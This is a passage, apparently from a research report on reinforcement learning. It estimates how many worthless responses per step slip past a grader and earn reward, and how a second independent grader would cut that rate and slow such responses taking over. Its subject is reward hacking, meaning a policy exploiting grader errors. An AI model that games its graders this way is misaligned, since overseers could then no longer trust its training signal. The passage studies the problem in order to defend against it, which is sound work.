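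Counting how many worthless responses earn a reward per step also gives a rough idea of what a second grader could add. The policy wrote 256 responses per step. If 2% are of one worthless kind and the grader accepts 60% of those, about 3.1 per step earn a reward. In the main runs, no kind that started below 1.9 rewards per step took over within 300 steps. If a second grader also had to accept each response, and it accepted 10% of the worthless ones with errors independent of the first grader's, the rate would fall to 0.3. The kinds that took over had first earned at least 234 rewards. At the lower rate, that would take about 760 steps, or fewer as training made the response more common. If the second grader accepts everything the first one does, the rate stays at 3.1.
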